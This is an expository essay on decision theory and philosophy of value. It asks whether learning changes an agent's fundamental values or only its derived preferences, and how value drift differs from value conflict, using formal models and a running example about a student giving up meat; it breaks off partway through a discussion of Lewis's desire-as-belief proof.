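# Whether new understanding changes an agent's values, and how value drift differs from value conflict

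## Values, understanding, drift and conflict defined

Value change is a change in what an agent cares about for its own sake. For most of their field's history, decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, modelled agents with fixed preferences, so only new information could alter a choice. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) surveys later work that lets preferences change as well. Learning is hard to classify because an agent that comes to understand something new often chooses differently afterwards, and the new choices alone do not show whether its values have changed too.

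Clara studies how farms raise and slaughter animals, and by the end of term she has stopped eating meat. She may always have cared about suffering and learned from the course how much of it goes into producing a cheap chicken. Or the course may have led her to care about chickens for the first time, in the way she already cared about people and dogs. Or she may have cared for years about both animals and eating what her family eats, and had to choose only when the course made the animals' suffering hard to ignore, so that she now feels rude refusing meat at Sunday lunch.

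Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) measured something close to this in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They had 730 Californian students read a philosopher's argument for vegetarianism and discuss it in class; half also saw a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students whose campus receipts were available, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% before the class to 23% after it, while the rate held steady among 226 students who had not taken the class. It is doubtful how far this result extends to other interventions. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, reviewed the most rigorous randomised trials and found no persuasive message that is well validated as a way to reduce consumption of meat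 and animal products. But even a large and lasting effect would not show which of the three stories about Clara is true, because all three predict a shift in opinion and a drop in purchases.

### Preferences, orderings and utility

A preference is a comparison. Clara prefers lentils to chicken if she wants the lentils more, and she is indifferent if she wants both equally. A preference ordering ranks a whole set of options in this way, from best to worst with ties allowed. Writing A ≽ B for "the agent wants A at least as much as B", the ordering has to meet two conditions:

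- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, which is indifference).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function U assigns numbers to the options so that A ≽ B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B). The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else in the agent's head; any set that preserves the order will do. For choices under uncertainty, the theorist computes an act's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this calculation, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must also be meaningful, as they are for temperatures.

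Actual people often fail the two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Her preference ordering is incomplete, so no utility function can represent it in the sense just given. Similarly, an agent whose values conflict may have no single utility function.

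There is also an old dispute about what a preference is. Many economists, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal, use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern in behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, arguing that merely redescribing Clara's behaviour could not explain it. On the behavioural view, the three stories about Clara could differ only in what else she would choose. Anyone who seriously asks whether her values changed is therefore taking the mental view.

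### Fundamental and derived preferences

A derived preference is one that an agent holds because of her other preferences and beliefs. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Clara is offered one of two lottery tickets and does not mind which until she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner. She then prefers that ticket because she wants to win and believes it is the winning one. A fundamental preference does not rest on the agent's other preferences and beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli explain "rest on" in two ways, which they expect to coincide in a mind that works well. In the metaphysical sense, a preference rests on another if the other makes the agent have it, in the way that wanting to win makes up part of wanting the left-hand ticket. In the justificatory sense, a preference rests on another if the agent would cite the other to justify it. A person who is repeatedly asked why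 she prefers what she does will eventually have no further preference to cite.

The content of a preference does not determine whether it is fundamental or derived from another preference. Some believers want to obey God because they want to do good and think that God commands it, while others want to do good because they want to obey God and think that good is what God commands. The two groups may act alike all their lives, even though the first fundamentally wants to do good and the second fundamentally wants to obey God. A preference can also be both fundamental and derived, as when a citizen wants democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it limits corruption.

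The decision theorist Richard Bradley has objected to the idea of fundamental preferences, arguing that even a taste for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on others, the chain would be either infinite, which a finite brain could not store, or circular, in which case the preferences in it would justify themselves. This is a fair argument that some preferences are fundamental, but it does not establish which ones are or how many a given person has.

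A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake and that guides its choices across many situations. Values therefore show up as fundamental preferences, but a fundamental preference may guide too few choices to count as a value. For example, someone may prefer the smell of old books to perfume for no further reason, and this may guide very little of what they do. Benson-Tilsen, in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency / values*, instead uses "values" for a kind of control exerted by minds that have large effects on the world, which includes much that most people would call skill or strategy.

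### Changed beliefs and a changed mapping

Clara's fundamental preferences determine what she would choose under any beliefs she might come to have. One can picture them as a mapping from sets of beliefs to rankings of options. Her choices can then change because her beliefs changed or because the mapping did.

Suppose a lentil dinner has a utility of 4 for Clara, and a chicken dinner has a utility of 10 if the bird lived well and −10 if it suffered. Before the course, she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the bird suffered, so chicken has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and she eats chicken. The course changes her beliefs, raising her estimate to nine in ten, but doesn't change the mapping from outcomes to utilities. Chicken's expected utility falls to −8, and she eats lentils.

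Now suppose Clara had known the nine-in-ten figure all along and did not mind, so a chicken dinner was worth 10 to her whether or not the bird had suffered. If the course makes her mind the suffering, the utility of a bird that suffered drops from 10 to −10, and the expected utility of chicken drops from 10 to −8. She again eats lentils, but this time because her values have changed, while her beliefs about farms are the same as before. A reader commenting on *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* made much the same distinction, saying that a person who stops finding a thing valuable has either re-evaluated it on new information or changed the value she puts on it.

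Learning can change an agent's values as well as its beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after learning from a letter that someone they loved has died. The news caused the change but gave the person no reason to think parties any worse than before. Formal models of derived preference can't represent this change in a fundamental preference, because they track how new beliefs change preferences while values stay fixed. Film of a slaughterhouse might affect Clara in the same way. To classify a case of learning, we therefore need to know how the new information caused the change, which is harder to find out than whether there was new information.

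### Information, understanding and integration

The arithmetic above reduces everything Clara learned to one probability, but a course usually gives its students more than that. A person can know a single piece of information, such as that a certain farm keeps its hens in cages, while knowing almost nothing related to it. Understanding is a grasp of how things are connected, which the agent can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with knowledge on this point and quotes the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes understanding as grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information.

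The moral case best shows what "use" means in the definition. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes someone who wonders whether she may eat meat, asks a friend and simply believes the answer. If the friend is reliable, she may now know that eating meat is wrong. Hills argues that understanding *why* it is wrong is a set of abilities. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason, give the reason for the conclusion, and do both in a similar case. She would have something to say about eggs or fish, while a person who only took the friend's word would have to ask again. Some philosophers think that this understanding is only knowledge of why something is wrong. Hills replies that, whatever one calls it, it takes practice and can't be passed from speaker to hearer as plain facts can.

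Integration is the degree to which new understanding is connected with, and usable by, the rest of the mind. Hills summarises the philosopher Robert Howell's view that a moral judgement taken on trust is liable to stay "cognitively isolated". Someone may know that helping the needy is right but feel no pull to help, or fail to notice that the judgement clashes with others she holds. Hills objects that a judgement taken on trust can fit in perfectly well, and that a person's own intuitions can be just as isolated from the rest of her thinking. That seems right, so the source of a belief is a poor guide to its integration. Cross-cutting understanding is the most integrated kind, and consists of many coordinated shifts across a mind. Benson-Tilsen calls this "diasystemic novelty".

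Weak integration is one explanation for why students in the California study who agreed, after the class, that eating meat is unethical still bought meat in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the others. Schwitzgebel and colleagues stress that the link between opinion and purchases was loose. The students' opinion may have had little connection to how they chose lunch. It may also have been outweighed by a competing concern, or some students may have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted.

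### Drift and conflict

Value drift is a change over time in an agent's fundamental values. To show that it has happened, one has to know what the agent valued at both an earlier and a later time. Value conflict exists at a single time, when an agent's values favour incompatible actions and no settled ranking decides between them.

The clause about a settled ranking in that definition distinguishes conflict from mere disagreement between values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences considers an architect who ranks designs separately by cost, beauty, fire safety and so on, and calls such a set of rankings conflict free if no two of them put any pair of designs in opposite order. Few important choices pass this test. An architect who has decided that fire safety comes before beauty still has rankings that disagree, but she knows what to do and so is not in conflict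 in the sense meant here. A decision does not prove that a conflict is over, however. The entry cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that an agent may stop deliberating and act with its moral and aesthetic conflicts unresolved. *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict* describes a man torn between his concern for animals and his wish not to be rude to his family. Whichever he chooses, he continues to feel guilty about the other, and he may try to make up for it by donating to an animal charity or being warmer towards his relatives.

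Drift is a change in values between two times, and conflict is a clash between values at one time, so an agent can show both, either or neither. If Clara always cared about suffering and only learned a new fact, she shows neither. If her old concern for animals now pulls against her old attachment to family meals, she is in conflict but has not drifted. If she has newly come to care about chickens, she has drifted, and she is also in conflict if this new concern clashes with something else she values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes a case of drift without conflict, in which a person who values staying child-free above being a parent adopts a child and afterwards ranks the two the other way round. The person's ranking is settled at each time. Calling this a conflict between the earlier and later selves would apply the word across two times and lose the distinction.

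Behaviour can also change while values and beliefs stay the same, as it would if Clara's canteen took chicken off the menu. A student named Marisa adopts the term "lifestyle drift" for changes in behaviour that often come from circumstances. The term appears in an undergraduate thesis condensed for the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can.

Marisa's interviews with eighteen members of the movement show how easily drift and conflict are confused. Twelve named a conflicting value, such as family or comfort, as a reason why they or others might withdraw. Marisa classifies these cases as "hierarchical value drift", in which an agent neither gains nor loses values but reorders those it has. A lasting reordering is drift, because the ranking of fundamental values has changed. But in her own example, she values frugality because it lets her give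 more to charity, and it counts for less for a while when friends invite her on an expensive trip. If frugality regains its importance after the trip, her values are the same as before, and the episode may have been a conflict in which she acted on the more immediate value.

### Two senses of "drift"

People use "value drift" to mean either any change in values or only bad changes. The EA Forum's *Value drift* page defines it neutrally, as change in the values of an individual or a community, and says it can be desirable because people sometimes grow wiser. Dakara, defining the term for the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, applies it to both people and AI systems and leans towards the negative sense, writing that values change "often in ways that weren't originally intended". Marisa found both senses in her movement, where people treat "any change" as the technical meaning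 but hear "loss of altruistic motivation" when someone uses the term.

The neutral sense of drift is more useful because it lets one ask whether values changed before asking whether the change was good. Unendorsed drift is the term for the narrower idea, drift that the agent does not approve of. Endorsement is an agent's approval, on reflection, of a value it holds or of a change in its values.

An agent may, however, disapprove of a change in its values beforehand and approve of it afterwards. The EA Forum page gives the example of meeting a future self who has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Many people would recoil, though the future self presumably would not. Marisa observes that people tend to think their own values are good, whatever those values are, so an agent that has drifted will often endorse the change by its new values. Anyone who calls drift unendorsed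 should therefore specify whether the earlier agent, the later one, or both do not approve. Approving of a change is also separate from noticing it. Clara might discover years later that she had come to care about animals without ever deciding to, and be glad.

The first question is whether new understanding changes an agent's fundamental values or only the preferences it derives from them. The second is how anyone could tell, when an agent's choices shift or waver, whether its values have changed over time or conflict with one another now.

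## Models of preference change through learning

On the standard view in decision theory, learning changes only derived preferences. For example, Clara may choose one of two lottery tickets, and winning has a utility of 100,000 for her while losing has a utility of 0. Before the draw, she gives each ticket a 0.001% chance of winning, so each has an expected utility of 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1, and she is indifferent between them. Then she hears that the left-hand ticket has won. Allowing for a small chance that she misheard, she is now 99.999% sure that it is the winner. Its expected utility rises to 99,999, while the other ticket's is at most 1. She now has a very strong preference for the left-hand ticket, although the utility of winning is the same for her as before.

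Nobody disputes that learning often works like this. The dispute is over whether it always does.

### The case for stable tastes

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977; Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes") that apparent changes of taste are never real, because fundamental preferences do not change and are the same for everyone. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, they took cases that seem to contradict this thesis and built a model of each in which tastes stay the same.

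A person addicted to heroin who takes more every month seems to be acquiring a stronger taste for it. In Stigler and Becker's model, the user wants euphoria and takes heroin to produce it. Euphoria enjoyed now runs down a stock of "euphoria capital", so producing the same euphoria later takes more heroin. If the user still wants nearly as much euphoria when it takes more heroin to produce, heroin use goes up, although the underlying preference has not changed.

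They treat fashion similarly. People who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s later stopped wanting them, though it is hard to see what they could have learned about shoulder pads. On Stigler and Becker's account, these people wanted social distinction all along. Suppose looking distinguished has a utility of 10, and a padded jacket has an 80% chance of achieving it in 1985 and a 10% chance in 1995. The jacket's expected utility falls from 8 to 1 because its wearer has kept up with what other people admire. Clara, too, may always have wanted the respect of thoughtful people and learned from the course which lunches earn it.

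Strohmaier and Messerli accept that an economist can usually find a stable-taste model that fits the behaviour. They deny that this is enough reason to believe the model, since a model with changing tastes will often fit too. For heroin, there is also evidence independent of behaviour. The drug acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are mental states that the nervous system realises, it would be surprising if heavy use left all the fundamental ones unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to have similar effects. The argument from the nervous system is a strong reply to the claim that tastes never change, because it does not rely on choices that either side can reinterpret. But it concerns drugs and bodily changes, so it is little help in deciding whether taking a course changes someone's tastes.

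Stigler and Becker also argued that assuming stable tastes stops theorists from inventing a change of taste whenever they need one. Bradley answers that the beliefs theorists have to invent instead "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes". They have to suppose, for example, that the stock of euphoria capital shrinks at the right rate.

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) makes a more general version of this complaint. A theorist can always keep an agent's preferences fixed by dividing the options more finely (a jacket that will impress people, the same jacket when it won't) and treating any change of taste as new information about which of the finer options is available. The agent then needs beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely divided outcomes, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible. She must also have given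 every relevant outcome some probability beforehand, so this approach can't account for awareness growth, in which she comes to consider possibilities she had never conceived of.

Some behaviour is also hard to explain by new information alone. A man fighting alcoholism may refuse to enter a bar because he expects to want the wine once inside. If his preferences were stable and he only updated on evidence, he would not need to protect himself from his later wishes. People also go back and forth between preferences as their circumstances change, whereas Bayesian learning keeps narrowing the possibilities and so can't easily be reversed.

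Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give the example of drivers who switched from large SUVs to small cars. The drivers had known for years that SUVs burn a lot of fuel, and SUVs were as convenient as ever, so Dietrich and List conclude that the drivers had begun to care about fuel efficiency. But petrol had also become more expensive, and Dietrich and List only presume that the change in taste would remain after allowing for the price.

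These replies remove the presumption in favour of stable tastes, but they don't show that any particular change was a change of taste. Strohmaier and Messerli believe that fundamental preferences do change, yet they think people who share this view should still try an explanation like Stigler and Becker's before rejecting it. Someone too quick to conclude that tastes in jackets had changed might never notice how jackets affect their wearers' social standing.

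### Bradley's three models of conditioning

To compare explanations of a changed preference, one needs to know what each of them holds fixed. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, distinguishes three models:

- Classical conditioning explains every change by new information. The agent's fundamental beliefs and fundamental desires both stay fixed.
- Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, lets her prior beliefs change as well. Her fundamental desires stay fixed.
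- Generalised conditioning lets her information, her prior beliefs and her fundamental desires all change.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, works out the mathematics within Jeffrey's version of decision theory. In this theory, an agent assigns a degree of belief and a desirability to each proposition, such as "it will rain" or "I eat chicken tonight". A proposition's desirability measures how welcome the news that it is true would be. A proposition the agent is certain of is no news, so its desirability is 0. The desirability of an uncertain proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Below, p and v stand for the agent's old degrees of belief and desirabilities, and q and w for the new ones.

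In classical conditioning, the agent becomes certain of some proposition A and adopts the attitudes that she already had on the supposition that A:

q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(X | A) = v(X and A) − v(A)

In Bradley's example, a guest is choosing wine to take to a dinner. He prefers white if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. When he phones and learns that they are serving fish, he prefers white, but none of his desires has changed. He already had the preference in conditional form, and he only learned which condition held.

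Evidence often only makes an agent more or less confident, and Jeffrey conditioning covers these cases. It uses a partition, which is a set of propositions (A₁, A₂ and so on) of which exactly one must be true. Bradley describes a man with hay fever whose friend sometimes serves lunch in the garden, regardless of how much pollen there is. Suppose the man assigns eating outside a desirability of 4 given low pollen and −6 given high pollen. At first he puts the chance of low pollen at 20%, so the desirability of eating outside is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−6) = −4. A better forecast raises the chance to 90%, and the desirability rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3. He now hopes to eat outside, though he likes gardens and dislikes sneezing as much as he did before.

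Generalised conditioning adds the possibility that the members of the partition have themselves become more or less desirable. Its two equations are:

q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The equation for belief is Jeffrey's. To find the new probability of X, the agent keeps her old probability of X given each Aᵢ and weights it by the new probability of that Aᵢ. In the equation for desirability, the bracketed term is the old desirability of X together with Aᵢ, plus the change in the desirability of Aᵢ. The agent then averages these terms using her new probabilities.

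Suppose Clara thinks she is equally likely to have chicken or lentils tonight, and that a chicken dinner has an 80% chance of coming from a bird that suffered. She knows this and does not mind, so any chicken dinner has a desirability of 3, while lentils have −3. The partition has two cells: A₁, in which a bird suffered for her dinner, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and A₂, in which no bird did, with probability 0.6. At the start, v(A₁) = 3, because A₁ is true only if she has chicken. A₂ covers lentils and chicken from a bird that lived well, so v(A₂) = (0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3)) / 0.6 = −2.

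The course teaches her no new facts but makes her mind the suffering, so that w(A₁) drops to −6. The average over both cells has to remain 0, which puts w(A₂) at 4. Her probabilities for the two cells have not changed, and the first equation accordingly returns her old probability of having chicken: 1 × 0.4 + ⅙ × 0.6 = 0.5. The second equation gives the new desirability of chicken:

w(chicken) = [3 + (−6) − 3] × 0.8 + [3 + 4 − (−2)] × 0.2 = −4.8 + 1.8 = −3

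The same equation raises lentils from −3 to 3, so Clara's preference has reversed without any change in her beliefs.

| Dinner | Probability | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken from a bird that suffered | 0.4 | 3 | −6 |
| Chicken from a bird that lived well | 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Lentils | 0.5 | −3 | 3 |

Chicken from a happy bird rises to 9 because desirability measures how good a piece of news would be compared with what the agent expects, and Clara's expectations for dinner now include something she dreads. Her preference for that chicken over lentils is no stronger than before, since the gap between them is 6 in both columns. Bradley calls this feature rigidity, meaning that the agent's desirabilities *given* a cell stay the same even if the desirability of the cell itself changes. He proves that an otherwise consistent agent whose conditional preferences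 are rigid in this sense must revise her attitudes by generalised conditioning.

Rigidity can fail, and Bradley notes that the most common counterexamples involve the agent's own actions. Once Clara minds the suffering, she may well decide against chicken, which makes chicken less probable. The table therefore describes her only until she starts to make up her mind.

A greater limitation here is that the model doesn't explain where the −6 comes from. Strohmaier and Messerli call models of this kind "input-assimilation" models, because they take some change in preference as given and calculate what else must change to keep the agent consistent. Generalised conditioning therefore shows that a change in fundamental desire can have an orderly effect on everything else an agent wants, but it can't show whether Clara's course produced such a change.

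The equations also require Clara to start with settled desirabilities. Bradley represents an agent who has not made up her mind as a group of "avatars", each with its own complete set of beliefs and desirabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student, Rory, with one avatar who rates biology at 10 and sociology at 5 and another who rates them the other way round. When she settles on biology, she loses the second avatar. In this model, making up one's mind is a kind of preference change, even if one of the avatars already held the view the agent settles on.

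### Preferences that depend on which properties motivate

Dietrich and List propose one way a change like Clara's might come about. Every option has many properties, but only some of them motivate the agent at any time. They call the set of motivating properties her motivational state, M. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. In state M, she prefers one option to another if the weighing relation ranks the first option's motivating properties above the second's. Her preferences can therefore change when a property starts or stops motivating her, even if she has learned nothing about which options have it.

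Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a student named Paris, who is choosing a degree. The only two properties that could motivate her are a great professor and lots of mathematics. Medicine has the great professor, physics has the mathematics, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation ranks having both properties first, then the professor alone, then mathematics alone, then neither.

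If both properties motivate Paris, she prefers medicine to physics and physics to biology. If only the professor motivates her, she still prefers medicine but is indifferent between physics and biology. If only mathematics motivates her, she prefers physics and is indifferent between the other two. If neither property motivates her, she doesn't care which degree she takes. A single weighing relation produces these four preference orderings, and Paris's first choice can change from medicine to physics and back while she knows the same facts about all three courses.

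Dietrich and List derive this structure from two assumptions. The first is that the agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. The second is that when a further property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it does not change. They prove that, if the possible motivational states are suitably related, an agent's preferences in all those states satisfy both assumptions exactly when a single weighing relation can generate them.

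Dietrich and List argue that their model makes testable predictions once a theorist adds a hypothesis about what motivates people and when. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can sort the options into no more than eight (2³) levels. This answers the objection that the model is flexible enough to fit any behaviour, but the added hypotheses have to come from psychology, and the model is only as informative as they are.

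The model can describe learning that increases a person's understanding without telling her new facts. Clara may already have known, in the way most people do, that cheap chickens suffer, and the course may have made this a motivating property of her lunch. Dietrich and List leave open what makes a property motivating, but they mention attention, emotional response and qualitative understanding as candidates.

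Strohmaier and Messerli's main objection to Dietrich and List's model is that its weighing relation never changes. Suppose that Paris dislikes mathematics so much that she ranks any combination including it below having neither property. Then she can never strictly prefer physics to medicine, whatever motivates her. She ranks physics lower if mathematics matters to her, and she prefers medicine if only the professor does. The weighing relation would have to change for Paris to become a passionate mathematician, and the model has no account of how it would. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality that would forbid such a change, and they doubt that any law of psychology rules it out. Shifts in what motivates people probably explain some changes of preference but not others.

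They also doubt that the changes in the model are fundamental. A weighing relation looks very much like a preference ordering over combinations of properties instead of degrees. If it is one, Paris's preferences about degrees rest on a deeper preference that stays the same, as in Stigler and Becker's theory. Dietrich and List themselves describe this as a possible reading, in which the agent has stable preferences over options *as she perceives them* and only her perception varies. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white is indifferent between them, but may come to prefer one after learning to tell them apart.

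Whether Clara's values changed therefore depends on what the weighing relation is, and Dietrich and List allow for more than one answer. It could be a set of judgements about which combinations of properties are better. In that case, Clara already judged a dinner without suffering to be better, and the course led her to apply a value she already had. Or it could be only a disposition to mind the suffering if it ever became salient to her. Such a disposition hardly deserves to be called a value, because otherwise people would already value everything they might one day come to care about, and nobody could ever gain a value.

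### Commitment and the intensity of an experience

Two people can also have the same experience and end up with different preferences. Models that take an initial preference change as given and derive what should follow from it do not explain this difference. The philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff developed a model in which an agent who has to revise a preference adopts the consistent ordering that differs least from her old one. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises Bradley's approach for, among other things, disregarding information about how similar the old and new preferences are. But both approaches take the initial change as given.

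Strohmaier and Messerli's own model is meant to cover the earlier step. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. Each witnesses a patient's tragic death. Both already knew that patients die, so they learn nothing relevant about either subject from it. Doyle switches to physics, while Paris continues with medicine.

The proposed explanation is that Paris was more committed to her preference. Commitment here means how hard a preference is to change, which is different from how strong it is. A fickle lover may want one person above all others on Monday and someone else by Wednesday. Conversely, most people only weakly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but reversing that preference would take something like converting to a religion of poverty.

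An experience has two features in the model: the preferences it suggests and its intensity. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine and has an intensity of 7. To find out whether an agent's preferences will change, one lists the rational orderings that fit the suggestion and adds up, for each, the commitments to all the old preferences that it would abandon. The preferences change if the intensity is at least as great as the smallest of these sums:

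I(e) ≥ min_C Σ com(R)

Here I(e) is the intensity of experience e, and C ranges over the orderings that fit what the experience suggests. The sum adds up com(R), the agent's commitment to R, for every old preference R that C gives up. If the condition holds, the agent adopts the ordering with the smallest sum.

Doyle prefers medicine to physics with a commitment of 6. Suppose that he also prefers medicine to biology, with a commitment of 2, and physics to biology, with a commitment of 1. If he ranks physics first, medicine second and biology third, he abandons only his preference for medicine over physics, a commitment of 6. Moving medicine below biology would raise the total commitment abandoned to 6 + 2 = 8, and putting biology on top as well would raise it to 9. The experience has an intensity of 7, which exceeds the smallest total, 6, so Doyle now prefers physics to medicine and keeps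 biology last. Paris's commitment to medicine over physics is 8. Any ordering that puts physics above medicine would require her to abandon at least that much, so an experience of intensity 7 does not change her preferences.

The condition can also serve as a standard for rational agents. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that people can carry out long plans only if their preferences are somewhat resistant to passing events. If a paper cut could reverse someone's choice of career, for example, she could never finish a degree.

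The model is weaker as an explanation. It requires intensity and commitment to lie on one scale, so that the intensity of an experience can exceed Doyle's commitment to medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity, but they admit that either quantity would be hard to measure well. Unless researchers can measure commitment before the event, saying that Paris was more committed adds little to the observation that she did not change her mind. Strohmaier and Messerli therefore call the model a hypothesis that awaits evidence.

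The model does suggest a less obvious effect of learning. Strohmaier and Messerli wonder whether someone persuaded by an argument that lying is wrong might become more committed to honesty without wanting any more strongly to be honest. If so, a course could change how long Clara's values will last without changing her present choices.

### Information as a reason and as a cause

In the lottery example, Clara's new information and her wish to win together justify her new preference. Strohmaier and Messerli hold that learning produces a merely derived change only when it works through this kind of justifying link. When a letter announcing a death ended an outgoing person's taste for company, the news did not combine with an existing wish to justify the change.

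The verdict would be reversed if the person had gone to parties mainly to see the friend who has died. The letter would then give them a good reason to stay at home. Their preference for going out would have been derived from a wish for that friend's company, and they could still have that wish after the news. The same letter, followed by the same evenings at home, can therefore change a person's values or leave them as they were, depending on why the person used to go out.

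Bradley makes a similar distinction within his theory of belief. He claims to describe only the rational effects of learning something, meaning those that follow from its content and what the agent already believes. A person can learn the consequences of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, or learn that there is a snake in the house by standing on it. Either experience is likely to change other attitudes in ways that the fact alone does not support, and rigidity then fails.

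However, as Bradley also points out, people are often unaware of all that they have learned, so a failure of rigidity does not prove that something other than reasons caused the change. This makes it hard to classify the effect of the film that half of the Californian students saw in their class on meat ethics. The footage may have upset some of them enough to create a new aversion, much as the letter did. It may also have taught them what life in a cage is like, knowledge that they could not have put into words but that was directly relevant to things they already cared about.

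Under Strohmaier and Messerli's definitions, a new preference is derived if a piece of information justifies it with the help of an older one. Information that changes a fundamental preference must therefore either merely cause the change, as the letter does, or justify the new preference without relying on anything the agent already wanted. Followers of David Hume deny that a belief can do the latter.

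## Whether a belief can change a fundamental desire

### The Humean argument

Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". David Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, takes "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief, and "passion" to cover any desire, however calm. On this reading, people use their beliefs to work out how to get what they want, but not to settle what they want in the first place.

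Modern Humeans often defend this with the idea that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the idea but recount Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of it, in which a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's notes. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, changing the list won't correct his mistake. If the detective wrote down butter, he should correct his notes.

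The argument about fundamental desires then runs as follows:

1. A belief ought to match the world, so evidence that the world is different is a reason to give the belief up.
2. A desire does not describe the world, so the same evidence is no reason to give up the desire. Clara can want hens to live outdoors while knowing that most of them don't.
3. Beliefs and desires are therefore separate states, and nobody is irrational merely for holding a certain belief without a certain desire.
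4. Reasoning can therefore give a person a new desire only if it starts from a desire she already has.
5. A desire that she reaches in this way is derived. So no belief can by itself require a new fundamental desire, although it may happen to cause one.

*A treatise of humean nature* defends the fourth step, in almost these words, as half of a strong Humean theory of motivation. The other half is that nobody acts without a desire.

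The third step is the weakest. Two states can have different functions even if having one commits a person to having the other. According to *Belief and Motivation* (2013), rationality requires someone who believes she has most reason to do something to be motivated to do it. If Clara concluded that she had most reason to order lentils but had no motivation to order them, her thinking would have gone wrong. Some Humeans can accept this. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) quote Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, who wrote that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. A person can therefore hold that every action requires a desire and also that a belief can make it irrational to lack a particular desire.

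### Valuing as believing good

When Clara explains why she cares about hens, she will probably mention the pain they can feel, not her own wishes. She may also regard her earlier indifference as a mistake. Both responses make sense if valuing something is, at least in part, believing it to be good. On this view, Clara's belief is at least part of her preference, rather than a separate state that the preference depends on, so the preference can still be fundamental. Evidence that hens' lives matter could then change her values directly.

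In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1999) considers a case that seems to favour this view. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered, so it seems that your belief overrode your desire to hire Neiss.

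Lewis replies that some desires are warm, such as the desire to have Neiss down the corridor, while others are cold, such as the desire to hire the best candidate. A cold desire can move people without enthusiasm. The hiring committee plausibly has such a desire, since its members would probably show it when voting on other candidates too. But a Humean could also credit Clara with a cold desire to do whatever is good, and then any moral belief she acquired would change only her derived preferences. This explanation is always available, like Stigler and Becker's explanations of changing tastes, so its availability is not evidence that it is true.

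### Lewis's proof

Lewis also tried to refute the opposing view mathematically, in these two papers, which first came out in 1988 and 1996. He gave it an exact form, the desire-as-belief thesis. Let A° stand for the proposition that A is good, and suppose for simplicity that things are either good or not, with desirability running from 0 to 1. The thesis is that, for any rational agent and any proposition A,

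v(A) = p(A°)

An agent wants A exactly as much as she believes A to be good. If Clara is 70% sure that it would be good for her canteen to stop serving meat, her desire for it to stop has a strength of 0.7.

Lewis adds an assumption that later writers call invariance, which is that learning that A is true does not change how much an agent wants A. He also assumes that she updates her beliefs by classical conditioning, the standard Bayesian method, so that her probability for A° becomes p(A° | A). If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, then

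p(A°) = v(A) = v(A) after learning A = p(A° | A)

The agent must therefore treat the truth of A as no evidence about whether A is good. Bradley and Stefánsson show why she cannot keep doing this. Suppose Clara thinks it equally likely that the canteen will or won't stop serving meat, and equally likely that stopping would or wouldn't be good, and treats the two questions as unrelated. Each of the four combinations then has probability ¼, and her desire for the canteen to stop is ½.

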